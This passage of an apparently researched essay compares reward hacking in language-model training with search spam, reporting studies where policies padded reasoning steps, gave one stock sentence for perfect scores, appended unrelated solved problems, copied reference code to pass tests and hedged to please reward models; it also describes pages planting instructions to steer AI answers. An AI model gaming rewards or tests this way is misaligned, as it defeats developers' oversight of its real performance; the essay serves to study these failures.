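This second comparison changed the reward model as well as the unit being scored. The ordinary reward model correctly predicted people's preferences only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness reward model was right 70.9% of the time on its narrower task. Workers agreed with each other more often about particular faults than about which answer was better overall, and both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question. Part of the benefit of finer feedback may therefore come from people giving better labels when asked more specific questions.

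The relevance judge gave +1 for each acceptable part of a sentence and −1 for each faulty one, and training added these up. Each judge limited how far the policy could exploit the others, although the relevance sum alone could reward padding. When the researchers removed the relevance judge, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large parts of the passages. Copied sentences are usually accurate, so they repeatedly earned the factual reward while also raising the completeness score. Removing the factual judge instead led to shorter answers with more invented facts.

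### One judge and four ways of using its scores

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) kept the judge fixed and changed the reward formula. Their judge was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. In the table, k is the number of steps marked correct, n the total number of steps, and y is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average over MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition.

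| Rule | How it uses the judge | Accuracy (%) | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | y for the whole answer | 41.13 | Adding an unrelated solved problem |
| Step average | 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y | Lowest of the four | Splitting work into more steps |
| Global step reward | Verdict plus step marks divided by n | 41.19 | Writing the solution as one step |
| Selective credit | Verdict, applied only to steps whose marks agree with it | 44.0 | Writing more steps |

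The policy can raise the step average by splitting correct work into more steps, a weakness that Gao, Xu and colleagues had found by padding solutions by hand. In one case, a solution grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later, with simple additions spread over several steps.

Dividing the marks by the number of steps had the opposite effect, favoring solutions with fewer steps. In a correct solution of five steps, each step earns 1/5, and a token in the last step gets credit only for that fifth. If the policy writes the whole solution as one step, every token gets credit for the full 1. Cheng and colleagues had seen their policy stop writing blank lines for a similar reason.

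Selective credit takes the advantage that GRPO gives to every token of an answer and sets it to zero for correct steps in a failed solution and for wrong steps in a successful one. A step mark can therefore cancel credit but never add any. Without a penalty for extra steps, the policy still learned to write very long solutions. The judge marked few steps in them as wrong, so the selection had almost no effect.

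Selective credit leads the single verdict by only 2.9 points. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so solving one more adds 1.1 points to the three-benchmark average. In the paper's main results, the single-verdict policy scored 85.4%, 30.0% and 20.0% on the same benchmarks, an average of 45.1%. That is higher than the 44.0% for selective credit, so changing the evaluation can matter as much as changing the formula. The exploits are firmer evidence than the ranking, because the number of steps changed in the direction each formula rewarded.

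Over six benchmarks, the policy trained with the generative PRM reached 47.4%, against 43.9% for the policy trained with verifiable rewards based on known answers. The PRM examined each step but gave only one verdict per answer, so its reward was sparse. The result therefore doesn't show an advantage for dense rewards. Because it examines the steps, the PRM can refuse to reward a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning, which may be why it did better than a check of the answer alone.

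Rahman and colleagues also trained policies on single verdicts from two simpler judges. Policies reached 33.5% accuracy with a judge that gave only a verdict and 34.0% with one that marked the steps without explaining its marks, compared with 41.1% with the judge that explained them. The reward had the same form in all three runs, so the large gap comes from the judge. Yet the judge that marked steps without explanations did slightly better than the one that explained its marks on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. Accuracy on such a test evidently doesn't fully predict how well a judge will work in training.

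The policy also exploited the single verdict. At first, Rahman and colleagues set no rules for the format of an answer. The policy attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, along with the solution. The judge evaluated the added problem and awarded full marks, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero. The reward used only the verdict, so no formula for step scores could have caused this exploit. The researchers stopped it by rewarding only responses that contained exactly one final answer and nothing after it.

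### Weak process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 2024 AIME problems, using only a PRM's scores as the reward. With a small PRM from Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To find out what the policy had learned, they took its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME and had a language model rephrase them without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the 0.395 that training had added. In a separate test with a larger Skywork PRM, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the score by only 0.02 on average.

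The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since the policy still solved almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

They also trained the policy with a Qwen PRM that looks for the first wrong step, and used the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is perfect. Cheng and colleagues' policy had exploited the same weakness in the minimum rule by answering "Thank you."

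In both cases, the PRM failed to distinguish good solutions from fluent or empty ones. The policy did not gain by adding up step scores. For the Skywork PRM, Tiwari and colleagues define a solution's reward as the score after its last step, which is meant to estimate the chance of success. For the Qwen PRM, they use the lowest step score. Both rules produce one number per solution, and GRPO gives every token in the solution the same credit.

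The Skywork PRM was a weak judge to begin with. Rahman and colleagues list its ProcessBench score as 36.4, compared with 65.7 for the judge behind their best policy. The score combines accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy on wrong ones, and 100 is perfect. But Rahman and colleagues also had a larger policy and 17,000 training problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy that solves almost no AIME problems produces few correct solutions to reinforce, so even an accurate judge might not have helped it much. Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy on verified answers for comparison.

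They did test how the judge's size affects a different kind of attack. They searched for 100 tokens that would raise the PRM's score as much as possible when added to flawed solutions, then added the same tokens to flawed solutions of other problems. The average score from the small Skywork PRM rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The average from the 7-billion-parameter version rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen PRM's fell slightly. The Qwen PRM resisted this attack best, but it was the one that collapsed within 100 steps of ordinary training, so testing it only with added tokens would not have revealed that weakness.

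### DeepSeek's decision against step rewards

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its R1 model and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how several research projects developed, lists the company's reasons: a step in general reasoning is hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also said that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the judge complicates the process.

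The difficulties with defining and judging steps apply only to small units, but the objection about reward hacking applies to any learned reward model. DeepSeek used none for R1-Zero, the first version, because it expected such models to be exploited in large-scale training. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows this happening with a reward model that scored whole answers for helpfulness. During training, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse.

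R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME after training with sparse rewards, which came from rules that checked the final answer and the format rather than scoring each step. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but had different further training, scored 39.2%. However, the base model was very large, so it could already find some correct solutions to reinforce. It is also too strong to say that learned rewards inevitably lead to exploitation, since Rahman and colleagues trained stably on a learned judge once they had fixed the format.

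### Proof steps judged in isolation

In the 2021 LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's highly rated sentences, the commenter William_S argued that judging small units could make hacking harder. He imagined an AI that can output only one step of a mathematical proof at a time, with a person judging each step without seeing the earlier ones. He did not expect reward hacking here, because a harder theorem can take more steps to prove without any step being harder to check.

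This is a good argument for small units, but it depends on two conditions that PRMs do not meet. A PRM reads the whole solution up to the current step, so earlier text can influence its judgment of later text. It also relies on learned patterns instead of rules of proof, so some invalid steps will get through. Suppose it approves 1% of invalid steps, and a policy writes 16 solutions to each of 1,000 problems, with one invalid step per solution. The PRM will approve about 160 of those steps, and training will reinforce whatever they have in common.

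The judge must check both that each step is valid and that the last step proves the theorem. Otherwise a policy could fill a proof with valid steps that don't advance it, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" or the same true equation derived a hundred times. A formal proof checker does both by applying fixed rules to each step and comparing the final line with the statement to be proved. A policy trained this way could still receive a single score at the end, for a proof in which every step is valid.

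### Exploits of a single final score

A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for correct answers that models had reached by guessing, searching through numbers or generalizing from a few cases. Depending on the model, these made up 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that benchmarks counted as correct. Their share rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

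Some of these cases are less serious than the name "solution hacking" suggests. One problem asks which six consecutive primes multiply to a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But multiplying the six primes proves that the answer is right, unlike guessing from a pattern.

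The language model that detected these shortcuts agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions and found only 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had confirmed. When models were asked to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they had no valid derivation, their accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. Their accuracy counting only solutions without shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. The study tested finished models, so it does not prove that rewards taught them to guess, but it does show that they make many guesses that an answer-only reward would reinforce.

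Training on code has produced clearer cases. *Kevin* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to write fast programs for graphics processors, starting from slower reference programs. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program or called it from its own code, which passed the tests without doing the task. The paper explains why training reinforced this so strongly. When a model cannot write a correct program, the copies may be the only answers that earn anything. Under GRPO's formula, if one answer in eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, its advantage is

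$$\frac{1-0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65$$

whereas each correct answer would have an advantage of 1 if four of the eight succeeded. The rarer the success, the more strongly training reinforces it, whether or not it is genuine. A stronger 32-billion-parameter model also found a way around the task by rewriting the easy operations and leaving the expensive ones to the existing library. The developers then gave no reward to any program that used the library's functions.

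A rule can also check the wrong thing. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answering questions about charts received a reward only for using the right format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, but its accuracy to only 1.1 times. Rahman and colleagues rewarded each solution for agreeing with the majority of 16 attempts. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

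*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested tool-using models and, comparing R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, linked training dominated by reinforcement learning with more exploits. R1-Zero's rewards were sparse, so sparse rewards do not prevent the problem. But the two models differ in all their training after the base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward type.

### Coarse and precise scores

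A reward can also be fine-grained in its values, even when it scores the answer as a whole. A reward model might give an answer 0.713, where a test can only return pass or fail. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this precision creates its own exploits.

One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally good answers because several people won titles that year. Yet one popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Farah's score was lower than the −18.8 the model gave Jack Sock, who won nothing.

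The problem can exist even if a reward model never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Suppose that fair answers score between 0.5 and 1.5 and good ones between 1.5 and 2.5. Every good answer then beats every fair one, so the reward model would score perfectly on a benchmark of such pairs. But the scores of two equally good answers can differ by almost a full point, and the policy can learn whatever causes the difference.

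Treating small differences as ties helps only up to a point. If scores spread evenly within each level and ε is the largest difference that counts as a tie, measured in levels, then the chance of recognizing a better answer from the next level and the chance of recognizing two equal answers are

$$1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\,(2-\varepsilon)$$

The average of the two chances peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. Replacing each score with its level, using a cutoff of 1.5 in the example, makes both chances equal to 1.

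GRPO magnifies tiny differences in reward because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If four of eight equally good answers score 0.70 and the other four score 0.71, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four answers were wrong and four were right. If all eight receive the same coarse score, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. A search engine can't treat equally good pages the same way, because it has to list them in some order.

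In practice, nobody knows where the levels begin and end. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four more times with a few of its connections randomly switched off. They group answers whose scores are probably close, then replace each score with its group's rank. This made training about 15% slower.

They tested the method on a reward with a known fault. In 80% of its training pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions correctly. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one used more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on the precise scores soon answered a riddle with "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino". It hedged increasingly and then began to follow instructions less well. A policy trained on the coarse scores hedged much less and kept following instructions.

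The 24 comparisons covered four existing reward models, three benchmarks and two strengths of the KL penalty. Coarse scores improved the result by more than one standard deviation in ten of them and made no difference of that size in the other 14. Those 14 include one large drop. With one reward model, average accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs failed completely. The drop does not count as significant because the failed run also raised the standard deviation to 28.3 points. All the policies started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

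Coarse scores also discard some real differences. On a benchmark that includes equally good answers, grouping one reward model's scores raised its success at recognizing ties from 41.4% to 78.5%, but lowered its success at recognizing better answers from 97.0% to 82.6%. A pass-or-fail test, which is coarser still, ignores small differences in style between correct answers, but it also gives a nearly correct answer the same score as a useless one.

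### When the exploits appear

The result of a comparison can reverse when training runs longer. The policy that learned to hedge had initially become better at following instructions, so a short experiment would have made its reward look harmless. Rewarding majority agreement seemed to work as well as rewarding verified answers for the first 150 steps.

The added problems that fooled Rahman and colleagues' judges appeared much sooner with the two judges that marked the steps of an answer than with the one that gave only a verdict. With the first two, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. With the third, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed. Somebody who stopped training at step 300 would have wrongly concluded that only judging steps causes reward hacking.

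## Quality classifiers, penalties and secrecy as countermeasures

Developers often cannot predict which exploit a policy will find, or how late in training it will appear. Search companies have the same difficulty predicting what site owners will do, so they have done more than repair individual ranking formulas. They built classifiers for low-quality pages, wrote rules and penalized sites that broke them, updated their systems often, had human raters check the results, and kept the details of ranking secret. Each of these defences has a counterpart in reward training.

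### Classifiers for spam pages

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues tested whether software could recognize spam from the page alone. They hand-labelled a random sample of 17,168 English pages from the 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004, and judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam. The true share was probably higher, because MSN's crawler already filtered out some spam.

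The researchers then looked for measurable features that set spam apart.

| Feature | Reason spam stands out | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the title | Some search engines gave title words extra weight | Pages with 24 or more were more likely to be spam than not |
| Average word length | Run-together words such as "freemp3" match queries typed without spaces | Half of the pages averaging 8 characters were spam, and all of those averaging 10 |
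| Compression ratio | Repeated text compresses well | 70% of pages with a ratio of at least 4 were spam |
| Three-word sequences | Random words form rare sequences, and repetition can produce unusually common ones | Spam was more frequent at both extremes |

The compression ratio, a page's size divided by its compressed size, averaged 2.1. It was the best single feature for detecting spam, but on its own it caught only 27.9% of the spam. Ntoulas and colleagues therefore trained decision trees, which apply a series of tests on different features to each page. They built ten trees in turn, each trained with more emphasis on the pages that earlier trees had misclassified, and combined their votes. On pages not used for training, this classifier caught 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages, or 1.3%.

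Those pages came from spammers who had never faced this classifier. Ntoulas and colleagues expected its accuracy to decline, because a spammer could fool one of the features by adding common words to meaningless text. They argued that an imperfect classifier would be good enough if it made effective spam more expensive than genuine content.

### Panda and content farms

Grammatical but useless articles were harder to detect. According to the notes of the 2025 call with the engineer HJ Kim, published by the US Department of Justice, content farms paid students 50 cents per article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Kim started Google's page quality team about 17 years before the call, around when this problem appeared.

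Google's best-known response was Panda, a ranking change it launched in the United States on 24 February 2011. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), Panda lowered the rankings of sites that copied others or added little value, and it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. When Google extended Panda to other languages that August, it typically affected 6% to 9% of queries, according to *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

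To define quality, Google asked people outside the company about sample pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *SEOs Chew On Wired's Interview With Cutts & Singhal On Farmer Update* (2011) quotes two of the questions, which asked whether raters would be comfortable giving the site a credit card number or giving their children medicine prescribed by the site.

A week before launching Panda, Google released a browser extension that let people block sites from their own search results. Panda addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked domains, even though Google hadn't used the blocking data to build it. This is good evidence that Panda found sites people disliked, but it doesn't measure how many good sites Panda lowered by mistake.

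Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) warned that low-quality content on part of a site could lower the rankings of the whole. This changed the incentive for content farms. If a search engine judges every page separately, each weak article gives the site another chance to match a query. But if weak articles also lower the rankings of the site's other pages, adding one can reduce the site's total traffic. However, site owners decide which pages belong to a site. Google suggested moving weak pages to a different domain, which could help the rankings of the pages left behind. Policies had similar control when they merged or split the steps that a process reward model was scoring.

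### Reward models trained on known exploits

Developers can add exploits to a reward model's training data, marked as bad answers. Earlier sections described two successes: judges that learned to reject empty "master key" responses, and reward models that became less biased toward jargon and vagueness. In both cases, someone had to notice the exploit before developers could train against it.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) automated the search for exploits by training a policy to write unusual, poor answers that a target reward model scored highly. They then added those answers to the reward model's training data as rejected examples. Ordinary RLHF was more stable with the resulting reward model. The method is more like hiring spammers to attack a new ranking formula than waiting for complaints. However, it can only add the exploits that its search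 finds. Training a policy against any detector can also teach the policy to evade the detector while continuing the behaviour it is meant to catch.

Panda judged whole sites, much as a check on the whole answer can be used alongside step scores. The experiments with process reward models show that such a check does little to prevent exploitation if training simply adds it to the other rewards. Gao, Xu and colleagues gave 5 points for a correct final answer, but their policy still collected more than 140 points from empty steps.

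Multiplying is stricter because the step scores count only when the final answer is correct, so padding a wrong answer earns nothing. But padding a correct answer still pays off. If the answer is worth 5 points and its step scores add up to 2.4, adding ten empty steps at 0.97 each raises the total from 7.4 to 17.1. The step total therefore still needs a limit, such as those that Clip, Delta and the minimum rule provide. Rahman and colleagues instead used the whole-answer verdict to decide which step marks could count, and their policy still learned to write longer solutions.

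### Spam policies and their state in 2026

Written policies forbid spam practices directly instead of relying on features that happen to accompany spam, as classifiers do. Google bans more than a dozen practices, including keyword stuffing, hidden text, paid links that pass ranking credit, and cloaking (showing a search engine one page and visitors another). It detects violations with software and, where needed, human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results.

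Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced three further policies:

- Expired domain abuse is buying an abandoned web address for its old reputation, for instance putting casino pages on a former medical site.
- Scaled content abuse is producing many unoriginal pages mainly to manipulate rankings.
- Site reputation abuse is placing third-party pages on a trusted site to benefit from its ranking signals.

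Google's rule on scaled content replaced one against automatically generated text. Google could no longer always tell whether software, people or both had written a page, so the new rule covers all three cases and depends on the pages' purpose. In April 2024, Google announced that, by its own measurement, its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%.

Site reputation abuse exploits Google's general presumption that a page is about as good as the other pages on its domain. This presumption helps Google rank new pages before it has much evidence about them, but it also lets an operator of casino pages benefit from renting space on a medical site. Panda had made weak content a risk to the rankings of an operator's own site, but a trusted site could host some of that operator's weak content and help it rank.

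A page's purpose is harder to establish than its word count. Reviewers consider whether the section matches the host's design and quality, whether somebody takes editorial responsibility, and whether the same text appears on other sites. No single factor is decisive. In one of Google's examples, a business publication hosts an unsigned article about CBD oils that was copied from a marketplace and can't be reached from the publication's menus. Google would probably act against that article, but probably not against a news site's cooking section with affiliate links if a named freelancer wrote original articles under the site's supervision.

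This policy now works differently in the European Economic Area. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) followed discussions with the European Commission about the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on dominant platforms. Since 30 August 2026, manual actions under the policy have not affected results shown there. Google may instead treat the offending section as separate from the main site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Outside the area, Google still penalizes the section.

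The European treatment only corrects the mistaken estimate, much as Google's later version of Penguin ignored bad links instead of demoting the whole site. An operator therefore risks losing only the advantage of a borrowed reputation. Google says it remains concerned that applying the law broadly could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its results.

### Explicit penalties in training

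Developers can also write rules for a policy. Rahman and colleagues stopped one exploit by requiring one final answer per response, and the ban on library functions in training for graphics code stopped another. Software can check exactly whether a response follows each rule.

Rules work less well when they measure the fault imperfectly. When Cheng and colleagues penalized word-for-word repetition, their policy repeated itself in near-synonyms instead. Singhal and colleagues' length penalty produced shorter but worse answers.

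Suppose an exploit adds g to the reward, a detector catches it with probability q, and training then subtracts a penalty c. The exploit stops paying when

$$q\,c > g$$

If g is 0.5 and the detector is as good as the boosted spam classifier, with q = 0.86, a penalty of 0.59 is enough. That classifier also flagged 1.3% of honest pages, and at that rate the average honest answer would lose less than 0.01. If the policy then finds a variant that the detector catches only 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 5. The average honest answer then loses about 0.07, but each of the 1.3% wrongly flagged loses more than 5 points. If those answers share a feature, such as being song lyrics with a repeated chorus, the policy will learn to avoid writing them even when a user asks.

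### Frequent updates and fresh comparisons

Google expected to make about 500 improvements to search in 2011, and had made more than a dozen ranking adjustments between Panda's launch and early May. According to the notes of the other 2025 call, which the US Department of Justice also published, Pandu Nayak said that Google also drops a signal when a better one arrives, when it performs badly or when changes in the internet make it less useful. Human raters help here because engineers fit most signals to data that include the raters' labels, page content and clicks.

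The equivalent in reward training is to collect new human comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Suppose 1% of answers contain a certain stock phrase before training. Of 1,000 random pairs of answers, only about 20 will have the phrase in exactly one answer, so the reward model has little evidence about whether the phrase makes an answer better. If training raises the share to 40%, about 480 of 1,000 new pairs will have it in exactly one answer. These pairs can provide the evidence needed to correct the reward model, but only if someone collects and labels them.

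*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes agents that learned to play video games using a reward model trained on people's comparisons of short clips. The researchers normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. When they used only clips from the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

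For language models, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes updating Anthropic's reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. With the amount of data held constant, people preferred the policy whose data included comparisons of newer models' answers. This suggests the newer data was more useful, though it does not show how many exploits the updates removed.

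PRIME, which derives token rewards from a verifier's labels, automates refreshing by continually retraining its token scorer on newly checked answers. In its experiments, a frozen scorer became less accurate as the policy changed, while the updated one did better throughout. This is the most direct evidence that refreshing helps dense rewards, but it comes from tasks with checkable answers, where new labels take almost no effort to produce. Refreshing is much more expensive for step scores that need human judgment, and DeepSeek gave the burden of retraining as one reason for abandoning process reward models.

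New comparisons do not help when the raters share the mistake. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, so retraining on their verdicts would have reinforced the mistake. Human evaluation kept separate from training has the same limit unless its evaluators have more time, better sources or more expertise than the raters who supplied the reward.

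### Secrecy and the Google Search case

Google's guidance on Panda listed 23 questions that a site owner might ask about quality, but withheld the ranking signals so that people could not "game" the results. Google's current spam policies also prohibit automated queries that check a page's rank. Without that rule, site owners could learn a great deal by changing pages and seeing how their ranks changed.

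Google does reveal some signals. As phones became more popular, it told developers that it would rank mobile-friendly sites highly in searches from phones, and it provided a tool for making pages load faster. Site owners who pursued these rewards had to make their pages work on phones or load quickly, which was what Google wanted. Secrecy matters most for signals that owners can raise without improving their pages for visitors.

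The question reached the courts in United States v. Google. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (5 December 2025) accompanied the final judgment on remedies for Google's unlawful monopolies. The judgment requires Google to share search data with qualified competitors, including a spam score for each page in its index and when Google first saw and last crawled the page.

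Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, who objected in court that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity". She argued that a competitor might leak the scores or lose them to hackers. Spammers often buy or break into legitimate sites and replace their content, and they could use the scores to find the pages Google trusted most.

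The data could plausibly do harm in that way, but only if it leaked, since the judgment does not make the scores public. Reid also had an interest in the outcome, because the same data would help Google's rivals. An earlier leak of Google documents named parts of the ranking system but did not include the curves and thresholds that determine their effect. The notes of the call with Kim suggest that those documents alone were not enough to reconstruct the signals, but that the data probably would be.

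Google asked the court to suspend part of the judgment during its appeal, but Judge Amit Mehta refused in May 2026. He found that data sharing was still months away and that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm it might cause, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026) reports that Google may ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for oral argument on their appeals as early as 9 December 2026. The court has therefore not settled whether disclosure would increase spam.

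### Ensembles of reward models

Concealing a reward model's code gives little protection in training, because the policy learns from the scores. Developers can make the scores harder to exploit by combining several reward models, as Google combines many signals. Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.1 × variance |
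|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 6.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Averaging the models' scores still ranks the exploit that works on one model above the good answer. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, ranks the good answer higher. None of the three rules stops an exploit that works on every model.

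Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a setup like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgment. When they picked the best of many answers, the two cautious rules nearly eliminated the decline in true score. With PPO, the same two rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

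Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They compared ensembles of reward models that shared their initial training on general text with ensembles of models that had each gone through that training separately. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model, and the separately trained models did better. But some exploits survived in every case because all the reward models made the same mistake. For instance, they all favoured answers formatted as lists, so the policy learned to write more lists.

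The formula for an average shows why adding models has a limit. If each of m reward models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With σ² = 1 and independent errors, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error to 0.2. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 0.6, and adding more models can never bring it below 0.5. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons learn the same human tastes. The judges that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested differed on emoji but all strongly preferred bold type, so combining them would reduce a bias toward emoji more than a bias toward bold type.

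The same difficulty affects a judge that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained the policy with one model and monitored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later the training reward model scored the policy higher than the held-out one did. Such a gap is a useful warning, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because both halves of the data came from the same pool of raters. Panda's comparison with blocked domains was a more independent test, since the blocking data came from people using search for their own purposes.

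These studies all used reward models that score whole answers, so they do not show whether an ensemble of step scorers would have stopped the one-sentence answer that received a perfect score in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments. The sentence contained no mistake, so several models checking for mistakes might all have given it a high score.

### Search quality since 2024

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) examined the combined effect of search engines' defences by tracking the results of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 7,392 product review queries over a year. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, which pay a site when a reader buys something, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text.

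Search engine updates noticeably reduced affiliate spam, though mostly for a short time. Google's results improved somewhat over the year. Product reviews are an unusually hard case because a single click can earn a commission, so these findings do not describe search in general. They also predate the March 2024 spam policies.

Since then, cheap AI-generated text has added to the problem. Graphite, a search marketing company, estimated in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) that about half of new English-language articles on the web were machine-written, compared with 14% of the articles ranking in Google. If that is right, Google's ranking filters out most machine-written articles, but the estimate relies on AI-detection software, which may miss the most carefully edited text. Kim was less optimistic in 2025, saying that people still complained about quality and that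 AI was making it worse.

### Pages written to steer AI answers

Search engines now also use language models to write answers from the pages they retrieve, as Google does in AI Overviews and AI Mode. A page can therefore succeed by having its content repeated in these answers. Trying to achieve this is called generative engine optimization.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO*. They had a language model answer questions from five search results, edited one of the pages, and measured how much of the answer then drew on it. Adding citations, quotations or statistics increased a page's visibility by up to 40%. Keyword stuffing, which had worked on early search engines that counted words, helped little or not at all. The model responded to the same signs of authority that mislead language-model judges.

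The Verge Today's *Google ai search spam policy* (2026) describes cruder methods, such as biased "best of" lists and "recommendation poisoning", in which a page contains instructions for a model to remember the site as an authority. In early 2026, a BBC journalist used such tricks to make Google's AI results name him the best hot-dog-eating tech journalist. Few other pages are likely to have addressed that question, so the test shows how easily a page can fill a gap but is weaker evidence about subjects with many good sources.

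Google responded on 15 May 2026 by adding attempts to manipulate generative AI responses to the definition of spam in its written policies. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that this extended existing rules to AI answers instead of creating new ones. Search Engine Roundtable reported that a general update to Google's spam systems finished rolling out in June. The revised definition again depends on the purpose of the content. A page of statistics with sources may be useful to readers, an attempt to steer a model, or both, and the text alone may not show which.

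## How a model in training differs from a search spammer

Search spammers, including people who write pages to steer AI answers, gain something outside the search engine, such as sales or publicity. A policy in training has no such outside gain. Training pushes it towards higher scores whether or not it has aims of its own.

Spammers hid stuffed keywords from visitors because their pages still had to sell something. A model in training only has to score well, so its exploits can degenerate into one-word steps, emoji or, without a KL penalty, gibberish.

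| | Search spammer | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Income from visitors | Updates that favour high scores |
| Feedback | The page's place in the results | A score for every sampled answer |
| Cost of an attempt | Writing, hosting, links and the risk of a penalty | Computing time, which the developer pays for |
| Time to adapt | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| Power to stop it | The search engine can lower or remove the page | The developer can stop training, change the data or discard the model |

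### Rankings and scores as feedback

Publishers learn about a secret ranking function mainly by looking at search results. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes rankings as the only signal publishers have. This signal is weak because it doesn't show improvements too small to change the order. If a page scores 3.1 and the page above it scores 3.6, the lower page's owner sees no change after an edit that raises its score to 3.5.

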